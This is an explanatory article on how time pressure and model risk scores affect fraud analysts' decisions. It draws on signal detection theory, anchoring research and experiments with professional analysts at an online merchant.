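# How Time Pressure and Model Scores Affect Human Review of Suspected Fraud

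## How a scored case reaches a fraud analyst

Fraud review means deciding, one case at a time, whether a payment, an account application or a benefit claim is dishonest. Banks, retailers and benefit agencies receive far more cases than their staff could read, so a statistical model first gives each case a risk score, a number that ranks it by how likely it is to be fraudulent. Most cases then pass or fail without a person looking at them. A model or a rule sends the rest, called alerts, to an analyst, who usually sees the score while deciding.

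This kind of review is still common in online retail, though it is slowly declining. The Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report*, a trade-body survey based on merchants' own figures, found that merchants manually screen an average of 21% of their orders, down from 25% in 2024. They declined 18% of the orders they screened. Just over half (52%) of the senior fraud staff surveyed expected spending on fraud personnel to stay flat or fall over the next two years.

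### From checkout to decision

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes one such operation. The researchers worked with professional fraud analysts and a large, unnamed online merchant. A random forest, which is a model that pools the output of many decision trees, gives each transaction a score between 0 and 1000. The merchant automatically approves transactions that score below 500, which make up 82.1% of the total, and automatically rejects those that score above 617, which make up another 3.2%.

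The headphones score 560, which falls in the review band. Transactions in this middle range go to analysts because their scores are too uncertain for automatic treatment. By subtraction, the band holds roughly 14.7% of transactions. The merchant's own rules also send analysts some orders from outside the band, and these make up another 6.2% of transactions. About 15% of the cases under review are fraud. This share is called the base rate, and its closeness to the 14.7% is a coincidence.

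The analyst opens the order and sees:

- the billing and shipping addresses, and the items in the basket
- the location of the buyer's internet address, with the type of browser and device
- the history of the card or the customer account
- the risk score

The analyst has three buttons: approve the order, reject it, or escalate it to a more senior analyst. The senior analyst investigates further, perhaps by looking into the buyer's online presence or by contacting the buyer to ask whether they made the purchase.

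Approving a fraudulent order costs a merchant more than rejecting a genuine one. After the merchant sends out the goods, the real cardholder complains, and the cardholder's bank passes the dispute to the merchant's card processor. If the complaint holds, the processor takes the money back out of the merchant's account. Visa warns merchants in its 2024 dispute guidelines that they can lose both the payment and the merchandise. Amarasinghe and colleagues add a surcharge from the processor, the risk of penalties if fraud runs high, and the tendency of fraudsters to return to a shop that let them through. They put the total cost at three times the order value. For a false rejection, they assume a 50% chance that the sale is lost, since an honest buyer may pay with another card, and a 10% chance that the customer leaves and takes away future business worth three times the order. The expected cost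 is therefore 0.5 + 0.1 × 3, or 0.8 times the order value.

| Decision | Buyer is honest | Buyer is a fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | no loss | 3 × order value ($600 on the headphones) |
| Reject | 0.8 × order value ($160) | no loss |
| Escalate | about 10 minutes of extra work | about 10 minutes of extra work |

The researchers took these numbers partly from transaction data and partly from conversations with the analysts. The 50% chance of a lost sale is close to a guess, because the data were not enough to determine it. For the escalation row, they also assumed that the senior analyst always gets the answer right. Amarasinghe and colleagues judge a batch of decisions by its percent dollar regret, which is the total losses divided by the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned.

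The table implies a break-even point. If *p* is the chance that an order is fraudulent, approving it costs 3*p* on average and rejecting it costs 0.8(1 − *p*), both as multiples of the order value. The two are equal when *p* is about 21%, and below that, approving costs less. An analyst who knew only that an order came from a pool with 15% fraud ought to approve it, and ought to reject it only if the evidence on the screen raised the chance of fraud above about 21%. This conclusion depends on the penalty for a missed fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues also tried penalties of five and six times the order value, and either one lowers the break-even point below 15%, so an analyst with no other evidence ought to reject the order.

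### Why the hard cases collect in the band

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes the general form of this arrangement, in which orders at or below a lower cut-off are approved, orders at or above a higher one are blocked, and analysts review everything between. The purpose is to use analysts' time where the model is weakest, but this also means that analysts see scores where they are least informative. An order that scores 30 and one that scores 950 differ greatly in risk, but neither reaches an analyst. Analysts get orders between 500 and 617, about an eighth of the full scale, and knowing that an order falls in that range already gives them most of the information the score could provide.

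In the merchant's review pool, about 15% of orders are fraudulent, and the break-even point is about 21%. These are the orders for which the right decision is closest to a toss-up, so a modest piece of evidence from the card history can change it. Jesus, Bento and colleagues ran an earlier experiment with the same merchant. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), they suggest that this closeness to the decision threshold may be why the score did not make their analysts more accurate.

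The score only ranks orders and is not a probability of fraud. If scores were probabilities, every order in the band would have at least a 50% chance of being fraudulent, and more than 50% of the band would be fraud instead of 15%. An analyst who reads a score of 560 out of 1000 as a 56% chance of fraud starts from a figure more than three times too high.

### An answer that comes late or not at all

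After the analyst approves the headphones order, the retailer may not learn for days or months whether it was fraudulent. The usual evidence of fraud in online retail is a chargeback, the return of money to the cardholder through the bank. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains that the cardholder must first notice the strange charge and then dispute it. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in one working card system, only 1% of affected cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and the large majority within a week to ten days. Disputes can take much longer. The limit for contesting a fraudulent online charge on a Visa card is 120 calendar days, according to the software vendor ServiceNow's documentation, *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa*. *Evidence Sufficiency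 Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time between a decision and finding out whether it was right a "blind period", during which nobody can directly measure how good the decisions are.

*On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that certain cardholders hardly ever read their statements, so some fraud on approved orders is never reported. Most approvals still get some test of whether they were correct, but most rejections do not. If the analyst rejects the headphones order, there is no charge to dispute, and an honest buyer who shops elsewhere leaves the same record as a thief who does. Only an unusual step, such as a phone call during escalation, is likely to establish whether the order was fraudulent.

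The gap is large in practice. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, worked with payment data from eBay, their employer. Their training sample combined about 2.06 million approved transactions, each with a fraud label, and about 3.91 million blocked ones with no label at all. (Those are the proportions of the sample, not of eBay's traffic.)

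Companies often fill the gap by assuming that the rejection was correct. *FAA Framework* (Shuster, Zaloof and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical workflow in which the outcome of the analyst's investigation becomes the transaction's label, which is then used to train the model. An analyst who rejects an order because of its high score therefore creates a data point that confirms that high scores mean fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) tested a fully automatic version of this loop on more than 500,000 bank account applications. The experiment retrained a model month after month and labeled an application as fraud whenever an earlier model had rejected it. In the validation data, the share of honest applicants wrongly flagged stayed at the intended 5%, but the true share roughly tripled over the run and reached 30% among older applicants. No human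 reviewers took part, so the experiment did not measure how much good analysts would have slowed the drift, though analysts who simply agreed with the model would not have slowed it at all.

One remedy is to check a random sample of cases, including some that would otherwise have gone through automatically. Deng builds a procedure on such audits, but proves that without some assumption about how quickly fraud changes, the same audit records could fit a current error rate of either zero or 100% on the automated cases. Audits also take time from the analysts who work the queue.

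This affects how well anyone can judge the analysts. An approved fraud leads to a chargeback that can be traced to a particular decision, but a wrongly rejected customer usually does not come back, so most feedback analysts receive is likely to be about the frauds they missed. That probably teaches some of them to reject when in doubt, even where the costs in the table favour approval.

### Laundering alerts and benefit-fraud flags

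Other scored cases have different deadlines. A money-laundering alert concerns a pattern of payments, often over months, and the bank's analyst has to decide whether it is suspicious enough to report to the authorities. In the United States, a bank generally has 30 days to file a report after it detects the facts behind it. The bank is not allowed to warn the customer about the report, and the customer can lose an account without being told why. The threshold for reporting is suspicion rather than proof, and the bank seldom learns whether its suspicion was right.

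In a benefit agency, the evidence is pay records, bank statements and facts about who lives in a household, and officials can normally ask the claimant questions. Instead of a shopper at a checkout, a family may be waiting for rent money while the agency reviews the case. A wrong decision can stop that income, produce a demand for repayment or lead to prosecution. Results from retail therefore apply only partly to benefits. Reviewers may well have similar habits under time pressure, but wrongly agreeing with a model's score can do far more harm than the loss of a pair of headphones.

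### Leaning on a score, well and badly

Some systems also show a flag, which marks a case as probably fraudulent. An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation, such as approving a flagged order. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of reviewed cases that carried a recommendation. Analysts at the merchant above saw a score but no flag, so calculating an override rate there would first require a rule for which scores count as a recommendation to reject.

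Psychologists and engineers have several names for going wrong with machine advice, and people often use them interchangeably. They describe different things.

Anchoring is staying too close to a number or verdict seen first, even when the evidence calls for a larger adjustment. For example, an analyst sees a score of 610, then finds that the order was placed from the buyer's usual laptop and is going to an address the card has used for two years. She would have approved the order at once on those facts alone, but because she saw the score first, she adjusts too little for them, settles on "doubtful" and escalates.

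Automation bias is accepting a machine's output instead of checking the evidence. For example, an analyst might reject an order because the screen flagged it, without opening the card history. Even if the flag was correct, the analyst made the decision the wrong way, and a record of outcomes alone can miss that.

Overreliance is following machine advice when it is wrong. For example, an honest buyer sends a birthday present to a new address, the system flags the order, and the analyst rejects it. The analyst may have been influenced by anchoring or automation bias, or may have reviewed the order carefully and been misled by the evidence. Counting these errors requires knowing that the buyer was honest, which is usually hard to establish once the order is rejected.

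It can still be sensible to use a good score. The model has been trained on far more orders than any analyst will see, and it may detect a link between device, hour and merchandise that no person would notice. If 19 out of 20 flags in a queue are right, an analyst can reasonably glance at the two or three facts most likely to contradict a flag and agree with it if they find nothing. This works only if the flags are accurate in that particular queue and the analyst is ready to decide otherwise when the glance turns something up. Accuracy is hardest to achieve in the review band.

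An activity log records little about how an analyst reached a decision. Two analysts might each reject a flagged order after 20 seconds, one because she recognises a freight-forwarding address from a dozen earlier frauds, the other because the flag suggested it. Their review times (the time each spent on the case before deciding) and override rates would be identical. There is also little public data on how analysts normally work. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, assumes that analysts take a median of six minutes per case. Its documentation could cite no public source for that figure, and its accuracy rates for analysts are also assumptions.

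A review is nominal when a person signs off but has no real effect on the outcome. The experiments, workload records, override logs and court rulings that follow all bear on whether an analyst's quick agreement with a flag reflects efficiency or nominal review.

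## What theory predicts when review time is cut

An analyst who has less time sees less of the evidence. She may then agree with more flags, either because she relies on them too heavily or because she has found too little to contradict them. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of yes-or-no judgements on uncertain evidence, distinguishes these two causes.

### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

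Suppose that everything the analyst learns from the screen, apart from the score, can be summarized as a single number, *x*, with higher values looking more like fraud. Fraudulent and honest cases overlap in *x* because some honest buyers ship to odd addresses and some thieves are careful. Sensitivity, written *d*, is the gap between the average *x* of fraudulent cases and the average *x* of honest ones, measured in standard deviations. At *d* = 0, the evidence doesn't help the analyst tell them apart. With a cut-off halfway between the two averages, an analyst would sort about 60% of cases correctly at *d* = 0.5, 69% at *d* = 1 and 84% at *d* = 2.

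The decision threshold is the point where the analyst switches from one answer to the other. It depends on what she believed beforehand and which mistake she fears more, and it can move while her sensitivity stays the same. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, for example, an automated aid changed where people set their threshold but did not make certified screeners any better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. Certified screeners had a sensitivity of 2.31, against 1.32 for novices.

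In the theory, review time affects sensitivity, *d*. If every second of looking adds a small, independent and noisy piece of evidence, the gap in evidence between fraudulent and honest cases grows in proportion to time, while the noise grows only with the square root of time. Sensitivity therefore also grows with the square root of time, so an analyst needs four times as long to double it. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, similarly attribute the trade-off between speed and accuracy to random fluctuations averaging out over time. On real fraud screens, evidence arrives less evenly. One line of the card history may settle a case in five seconds, and an analyst who has read everything gains nothing from another minute.

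### A worked example

The following numbers come from an illustrative model, not from data. The score enters the model as *L*, the prior log odds, meaning the natural logarithm of the odds of fraud before the analyst looks at anything else. *L* = 0 means an even chance of fraud. The example uses *L* = 1, or odds of 2.7 to 1, so 73% of flagged cases are fraud.

Let *x* follow a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on −*d*/2 for honest cases and +*d*/2 for fraud. Under Bayes' rule, evidence *x* then shifts the log odds by exactly *d*·*x*. An analyst who regards the two kinds of mistake as equally costly should override the flag when

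*L* + *d*·*x* < 0,

because an honest case has then become more likely than a fraudulent one. The condition is the same as *x* < −*L*/*d*, and it becomes very demanding when *d* is small. At 15 seconds, with *d* = 0.5, the analyst needs an *x* below −2. Honest cases average −0.25, so only those at least 1.75 standard deviations below their own average qualify, and that is 4% of them. The general formula for the share of wrongly flagged cases that she clears is Φ(*d*/2 − *L*/*d*), where Φ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below a given value. For correctly flagged frauds it is Φ(−*d*/2 − *L*/*d*).

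| Review time | *d* | Wrongly flagged cases cleared | Override rate | Honest cases cleared per 1,000 flags (of 269) | Frauds cleared per 1,000 flags (of 731) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 0.5 | 4% | 2% | 11 | 9 |
| 60 seconds | 1 | 31% | 13% | 83 | 49 |
| 240 seconds | 2 | 69% | 23% | 186 | 49 |

This reviewer gives the score the correct weight, but she still overrides only one flag in 50 when she has 15 seconds per flag. A low override rate therefore does not by itself prove anchoring.

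Someone who agreed with every flag without reading it would be right 731 times in 1,000. The 15-second reviewer is right 733 times, the 60-second reviewer 765 times and the 240-second reviewer 868 times. At 15 seconds, the review adds almost no accuracy, and the fault lies with whoever set the time limit, not with the analyst.

An unbiased reviewer who is hurried leans towards the decision that the prior favours, which may be approval. At the merchant that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, 15% of the review pool was fraudulent, below the break-even point of about 21%, so a hurried but unbiased analyst there would lean towards approving.

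The model assumes that *x* is evidence independent of the score. This is doubtful in practice, because the score already reflects many of the facts on the analyst's screen. If it reflects a mismatch between two addresses, for example, an analyst who also weighs the mismatch is double-counting it. A sensible reviewer would give such facts less weight, and so would override the score even less often than the table suggests.

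In the model, honest and fraudulent cases also have the same spread. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* found signs that the spreads are unequal for professional baggage screeners. When the experimenters told screeners to call more bags suspicious, the usual estimate of *d* fell, though the instruction should have moved only the threshold. A measure that allowed for unequal spreads did not change significantly. The spreads are probably unequal in fraud review too, because fraudulent purchases vary more in how suspicious they look than honest ones do. A manager who estimated *d* from decision records could then mistake a change in caution for a change in skill.

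### Anchoring as extra weight on the score

Anchoring can be added to the same formula by putting a weight, *w*, on the score, so that the reviewer overrides when *w*·*L* + *d*·*x* < 0. An unbiased reviewer has *w* = 1 and an anchored one has *w* above 1. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a more general version with separate weights on the evidence in the case, the machine's output and the reviewer's prior belief. Anchoring is again a weight above 1 on the machine's output. The uses they had in mind included the review of flagged invoices, and they then tested on volunteers whether extra time reduces anchoring.

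If the 60-second reviewer doubles the weight she puts on the score, she clears 7% of wrongly flagged cases instead of 31%, and her override rate drops from 13% to 2%. The unbiased reviewer had the same override rate at 15 seconds, and other changes can produce it too.

| Reviewer | Review time | Flags that are correct | Override rate | Wrongly flagged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased and hurried | 15 seconds | 73% | 2% | 4% |
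| Anchored, with double weight on the score | 60 seconds | 73% | 2% | 7% |
| Unbiased, but treats a missed fraud as 2.7 times as costly as a false rejection | 60 seconds | 73% | 2% | 7% |
| Unbiased and unhurried, with better flags | 240 seconds | 95% | 2% | 32% |

The anchored reviewer and the one who fears missed fraud make identical decisions in this example, because doubling the weight on *L* = 1 adds 1 to the log odds, and so does a cost ratio of 2.7, whose natural logarithm is about 1. Telling them apart requires decisions across a range of scores. Extra weight has a larger effect the further *L* is from zero, while fear of missed fraud adds the same amount at every score. Measuring the weight also requires knowing *d*, which could be estimated from reviewers who judge the same cases at the same speed without seeing the score. If hurried reviewers override far less than their measured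 *d* would justify, and costs do not explain the difference, the unbiased model is wrong and anchoring is a good candidate explanation.

A reviewer can also weigh the score properly but misunderstand what it means. If an analyst reads a score of 560 as a 56% chance of fraud, the error is in *L* rather than *w*. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, note that operators accept advice more readily when they judge it reliable. Fraud analysts seldom find out that a rejected buyer was honest, so they could easily go on believing that flags are more reliable than they are. Training on what scores mean might correct that, but it would not help an analyst who knows the right odds and still fails to move away from them.

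The weight can also be too low. *Prior information differentially affects discrimination decisions and subjective confidence reports* found that people in a perceptual task gave prior information less weight than it deserved, even after a delay that gave them more time to process it. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* found that people's thresholds were further from the ideal when the evidence was weaker. A time limit weakens the evidence, so hurried analysts may not move their threshold as far as the worked example requires. If they move it too little, they will override more than 2% of flags, and many of those overrides will be mistakes.

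### Stopping early to save time

People may give a score too much weight because they anchor on it. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder et al., 2017) explains anchoring as a sensible way to save effort. In this account, a person starts from the anchor and considers one small change after another. The more plausible the new value is compared with the current one, the more likely the person is to accept it. After enough steps the starting point no longer matters, but each step takes time, so the person stops at the number of steps that best balances time spent against expected error. That number is small, which leaves the final estimate too close to the anchor. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) had already made the core of this argument, showing that such a reasoner can reach fairly accurate answers long before the anchor loses its influence.

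If the account is right, people should adjust less when the penalty for taking time rises and more when the penalty for errors rises. In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) tested this with online volunteers, who predicted when a bus would leave after seeing ten earlier departure times. The volunteers had no deadline, but in some rounds they lost points for each second of thought, and in some they lost points for errors.

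In the experiment closest to fraud review, the volunteers first had to say whether the bus would leave before or after an anchor time chosen by the experimenters. They moved on average 37.2% of the distance from the anchor to the right answer when there was no penalty for taking longer, and 28.2% when they lost points for it. In a separate experiment where volunteers started from their own guess, the drop was larger, from 50.7% to 31.0%.

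When the decision is yes or no, an analyst can adjust partway from a flag's score and still agree with the flag. Suppose a flag suggests a 73% chance of fraud, the evidence justifies only 10%, and the analyst overrides below 50%. Among volunteers who were given an anchor and penalized for errors, those with no time penalty moved 44.4% of the way, and those with one moved 32.0%. An analyst who adjusted by the same proportions would end at about 45% without a time penalty and override the flag. With a time penalty, she would stop at about 53% and agree with it, and the log would not record her adjustment.

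A "rational" choice here is one that makes sense given the consequences the reviewer herself faces. If her employer counts cases per hour and nobody tells her about the honest buyers she turned away, stopping early is rational for her, even though it may leave the employer and the buyers worse off.

The most serious dispute is over anchors provided by someone else, such as fraud scores. Lieder's own survey of earlier work includes experiments in which neither time pressure nor financial incentives changed how strongly a provided anchor influenced people's estimates. Some psychologists concluded that these anchors work differently, through selective accessibility, in which thinking about a number brings to mind facts that fit it. If so, an analyst who has seen a flag would notice mainly the suspicious details, and extra time might only help her find more of them. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments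 of Visual Stimuli* cites studies that found no sign of adjustment in the standard anchoring experiment. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found that grogginess after waking at night did not strengthen anchoring, although people with fewer mental resources ought to adjust less.

The bus experiment is evidence on the other side, since it used provided anchors and people still adjusted less when they lost points for taking longer. Repeated failures to find that effect would refute the account, at least for scores and flags. Lieder and colleagues also point out that they tested only two levels of that penalty, so they could not tell whether adjustment shrinks gradually or whether people switch between a slow mode and a fast one. If it shrinks gradually, every second cut from review time does a little harm. If people switch modes, a manager could trim review times for months with no visible effect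 and then lose most of the checking at once.

### Evidence that builds up while the analyst looks

The worked example fixes the review time in advance, but evidence-accumulation models also explain when a person decides. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues used a model in which two counters race, one for each possible answer. Each counter starts at a random low level and climbs at its own speed. The first to reach its threshold, the amount of evidence a person needs before answering, determines the answer. A person in a hurry can lower both thresholds, which leads to faster answers and more errors.

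Automated advice can affect the race by speeding up the counter for the recommended answer (excitation) or slowing down the counter for the other answer (inhibition). Strong enough excitation would trigger a decision before the person had taken in anything about the case. Inhibition cannot do this, because the winning counter still needs evidence from the case to climb.

Strickland and colleagues tested which one people use by having 24 participants judge whether pairs of simulated aircraft would pass too close to each other. Each participant made 2,400 decisions, with up to eight seconds for each. They made half the decisions alone and half with an aid that was right nine times out of ten, about as accurate as the participants.

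| | With the aid | Similar cases without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was correct | 94% | 89% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 73% | 89% |
| Time to a correct answer when the advice was correct | 2.08 seconds | 2.03 seconds |
| Time to a correct answer when the advice was wrong | 2.48 seconds | 2.02 seconds |

Good advice made people more accurate but no faster, and bad advice slowed those who resisted it. Inhibition produces this pattern, and in the fitted model it was much the larger of the two effects. In fraud review, the equivalent would be a flag that makes reviewers slower to approve a case but no faster to reject it. A tighter time limit would then affect overrides most, because they take longest.

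Inhibition would be the wrong explanation for fraud review if correct flags made analysts much faster, or if analysts rejected flagged orders before opening the history. That is quite possible. The experiment penalised wrongly accepting advice nine times as heavily as wrongly rejecting it, and Strickland and colleagues suggest that people may rely on excitation when accepting wrong advice carries little penalty or when they know the aid is better than they are. Both conditions could hold in a fraud queue. The participants could also see all the information at once and answered in about two seconds, whereas a fraud analyst takes longer and has to choose what to open. *Automated decision aids* (2023) varied the aid's reliability to see when people treat it as an adviser and when as a trigger. Wrong advice again produced more errors than no advice. The effect may not be specific to advice from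 machines, since *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* found that evidence built up at the same speed whether the advice came from an AI or a human.

The two kinds of model can make different predictions about whether more time helps. In the worked example, the score gives "fraud" a fixed head start, which the evidence gradually overcomes. But Strickland and colleagues found that advice changed how fast the counters accumulated evidence, and a version of the model in which advice shifted the thresholds did no better. Diaz, Pisauro and colleagues (2024), in *Prior probability biases perceptual choices by modulating the accumulation rate*, reached a similar conclusion about prior expectations in a perceptual task. If a fraud score works this way, it keeps influencing the analyst for as long as they review the case, and more time does not weaken that influence.

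The effect of longer review can depend heavily on whether the flag gives the reviewer a fixed head start towards "fraud" or keeps pushing her that way throughout the review. If the flag's contribution to the log odds in the worked example instead grows in proportion to review time and reaches 1 at 60 seconds, she clears 40% of wrongly flagged cases at 15 seconds, 31% at 60 and only 16% at 240. She gets worse with time because the flag pushes her towards "fraud" faster than the average honest case pushes her back. If the flag's push is a quarter as strong, more time helps, but the share she clears rises only from 55% to 69%, compared with 4% to 69% under a fixed head start. An experiment that gave reviewers more time and counted the wrong flags they cleared could distinguish the two. A steep rise would favour the fixed head start, while a flat or falling line would mean that longer reviews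 alone cannot correct overreliance.

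## Experiments with working fraud analysts

In two experiments, the same three professional fraud analysts judged real orders from the same online merchant, sometimes with the risk score visible and sometimes without it. Jesus and colleagues published the first experiment in 2021, and Amarasinghe and colleagues published the second in 2022. In both, the analysts worked faster when they could see the score. Their accuracy fell in the 2021 experiment and rose in the 2022 one.

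Neither experiment reported an override rate or set a time limit, so neither can show whether extra time helps a reviewer clear wrong flags.

### The 2021 experiment

Six of the seven researchers worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. The team selected 1,300 transactions from the merchant's review band in November 2019 so that about half were fraudulent, although the real share is about 15%. The analysts could approve or reject an order but not escalate it.

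The experiment had three stages, always in the same sequence. The analysts first judged 200 transactions from the order details alone, then 200 others with the risk score added, and finally 900 more with both the score and an explanation of it. Each explanation listed the six features that had moved the score most, in red if they pushed it towards fraud and in green if they pushed it away. Three standard methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, each produced the explanations for 300 transactions.

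| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds rejected | Honest orders rejected | Mean time | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s | 0.41 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s | −0.02 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s | 0.53 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s | 0.30 |
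| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s | 0.15 |

Adding the score cut the mean time by 25%, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p < 0.01). The evidence for the 11-point fall in accuracy is weaker (p = 0.08). If the score had no effect on accuracy, a gap at least that large would still appear about 8% of the time. Most researchers require a p-value below 0.05, but Jesus and colleagues set their limit at 0.10 because they considered missing a real effect as bad as reporting a false one. The changes in frauds caught and in honest orders rejected were not significant even at the 0.10 limit.

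The published percentages imply that the analysts rejected 33 of 92 frauds and 17 of 108 honest orders without the score, and 26 of 104 frauds and 18 of 92 honest orders with it. The batch reviewed with the score had a higher share of fraud, which lowered accuracy because the analysts approved most orders. If both batches had been exactly half fraud, accuracy would have fallen from about 60% to 53%. About a third of the reported drop therefore comes from the mix of cases, which further weakens an already marginal result.

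The evidence that the score reduced agreement is just as weak. All three analysts judged about an eighth of the cases in each stage. Pairs of analysts agreed on an average of 77% of these shared cases without the score and 63% with it. The analysts approved about 77% of orders, and two people who approved 77% at random would agree 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²), so 63% is no better than chance (a kappa of about 0, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is surprising, because seeing the same score should make their verdicts more alike. But the percentages are consistent with a shared set of only 20 cases, with unanimous verdicts on 13 without the score and 9 with it. Jesus and colleagues suspected that the set was too small.

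### The 2022 experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Feedzai, tried to make the test more like the analysts' real work. They kept the true fraud rate of 15% and let the analysts escalate. Each arm of the experiment was a set of 500 transactions shown with the same information. With only three analysts, they could not assign different people to different arms, so they divided the transactions among the arms at random. The analysts again reviewed the details-only arm first, then the arm with the score, and finally the arm with the explanations.

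They also replaced accuracy as the main measure with percent dollar regret (PDR), the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions:

PDR = Σᵢ vᵢ · [α · (fraud approved)ᵢ + (β + δλ) · (honest order rejected)ᵢ] ÷ Σᵢ vᵢ · (1 + λ) · (honest order)ᵢ

Here *vᵢ* is the value of order *i*, and each condition in words counts as 1 if it is true of that order and 0 if it is not. The other symbols are the costs behind the headphones example: α = 3 for a missed fraud, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 for the chances that a false rejection loses the sale or the customer, and λ = 3 for the customer's future business. (The paper prints α as −3, but the formula needs a positive number.)

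Suppose an analyst reviews 20 orders of $100 each, and three are fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 17 × $400, or $6,800, counting future business. Approving everything would lose 3 × $300, for a PDR of 13.2%, and rejecting everything would lose 17 × $80, for a PDR of 20%.

| | Order details only | Details and score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.6% | 82.2% |
| Frauds caught | 48.6% | 49.3% |
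| Honest orders rejected | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| All orders approved | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| All orders rejected | 22.4% | 17.0% |
| All orders escalated | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Mean time, including escalation | 79.2 s | 51.3 s |
| PDR | 9.5% | 8.9% |

The rise in accuracy was significant (p = 0.03) and came almost entirely from analysts approving more honest orders. They still caught only about half of the frauds. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because approving every order would have let every fraud through and still been right about 85% of the time, which is more often than the analysts were in any arm.

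The fall in PDR was too small to distinguish from chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the score did not reduce missed frauds, the costlier mistake. They found no significant difference under any of the other cost assumptions they tried.

The score may still have saved money. If all orders had the same value, the drop in false rejections should have lowered PDR by about 1.3 points (6.7 × 0.8 ÷ 4), which is too little for the experiment to detect reliably. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, reanalysed the data and estimated a PDR of 9.2% for the analysts who saw the score, with a 90% confidence interval from 6.8% to 11.2%.

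The analysts also rejected fewer orders when they could see the score. Anyone who misread the score as a percentage chance of fraud would have become more suspicious instead. These analysts knew the system well and probably didn't make that mistake, but a new recruit might.

### Where the saved time came from

The decision times published by Amarasinghe and colleagues include a penalty of 600 seconds for every escalated order, which their appendix lists and which allows for the senior analyst's work. In the details-only arm, where 5.9% of orders were escalated, the penalty adds an average of 35.4 seconds per order. Subtracting each arm's average penalty from its published mean leaves the analysts' own time.

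| What the analysts saw | Published mean time | Average escalation penalty | Analysts' own time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 79.2 s | 35.4 s | 43.8 s |
| Details and score | 51.3 s | 13.2 s | 38.1 s |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 67.3 s | 19.2 s | 48.1 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 65.6 s | 16.8 s | 48.8 s |
| Score and LIME | 57.7 s | 15.6 s | 42.1 s |
| Score and random explanation | 56.3 s | 7.2 s | 49.1 s |
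| Score and irrelevant explanation | 62.2 s | 9.6 s | 52.6 s |

The score saved 27.9 seconds per order, and about 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations. The analysts' own time fell by less than six seconds, or 13%. The published significance tests used the combined times, so they do not show whether the drop in the analysts' own time is statistically significant.

Fewer escalations save the merchant money, because senior analysts are expensive. But the figure of ten minutes per escalation is an estimate, and at five minutes the total time saved would fall from about 28 seconds to about 17.

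It is also unclear whether the extra escalations in the details-only arm were a waste. The score may have settled analysts' doubts, or it may have made them less willing to ask for help. They said they were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score and 12% without it, yet they caught almost the same share of frauds. Analysts' own review time is an awkward measure of review quality here, because it differed by only a few seconds with and without the score, while how often a second person looked at the case changed much more.

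The three analysts also differed considerably in speed, but not significantly in how much money their decisions lost. With so few people this is weak evidence, but it does not support assuming that slower analysts are more careful.

### Explanations, real and fake

In the 2021 experiment, analysts were five to nine points more accurate with an explanation than with the score alone, but none of these differences was significant. The three explanation methods, SHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME, also gave different reasons for the same score. On a typical order, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their listed features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME used just 34 of the 111 available features, and one of them appeared in nearly 90% of its explanations, so analysts could learn little from that feature about a particular order.

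Amarasinghe and colleagues added two kinds of fake explanation as a placebo. One listed features picked at random from the full set. The other listed facts with no bearing on fraud, such as the number of cents in the price or the last two digits of the transaction's ID. If real explanations help because of the information they give about the order, they should help more than the fakes do.

Accuracy was between 80.9% and 83.2% with the five kinds of explanation, real or fake, compared with 82.2% for the score alone. PDR was between 9.0% and 11.6%, and no difference from the score alone was significant. However, TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP used in both experiments, made the analysts significantly slower.

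The analysts could tell that the fake explanations were poor. They rated the information on the screen much lower when it included fake explanations, although they still had the same order details and score. Real explanations made them more confident, and with LIME they said they were sure in 36% of cases. Neither kind of explanation changed their decisions much. When a bank surveys its analysts, they may therefore praise an explanation tool that does not improve their work.

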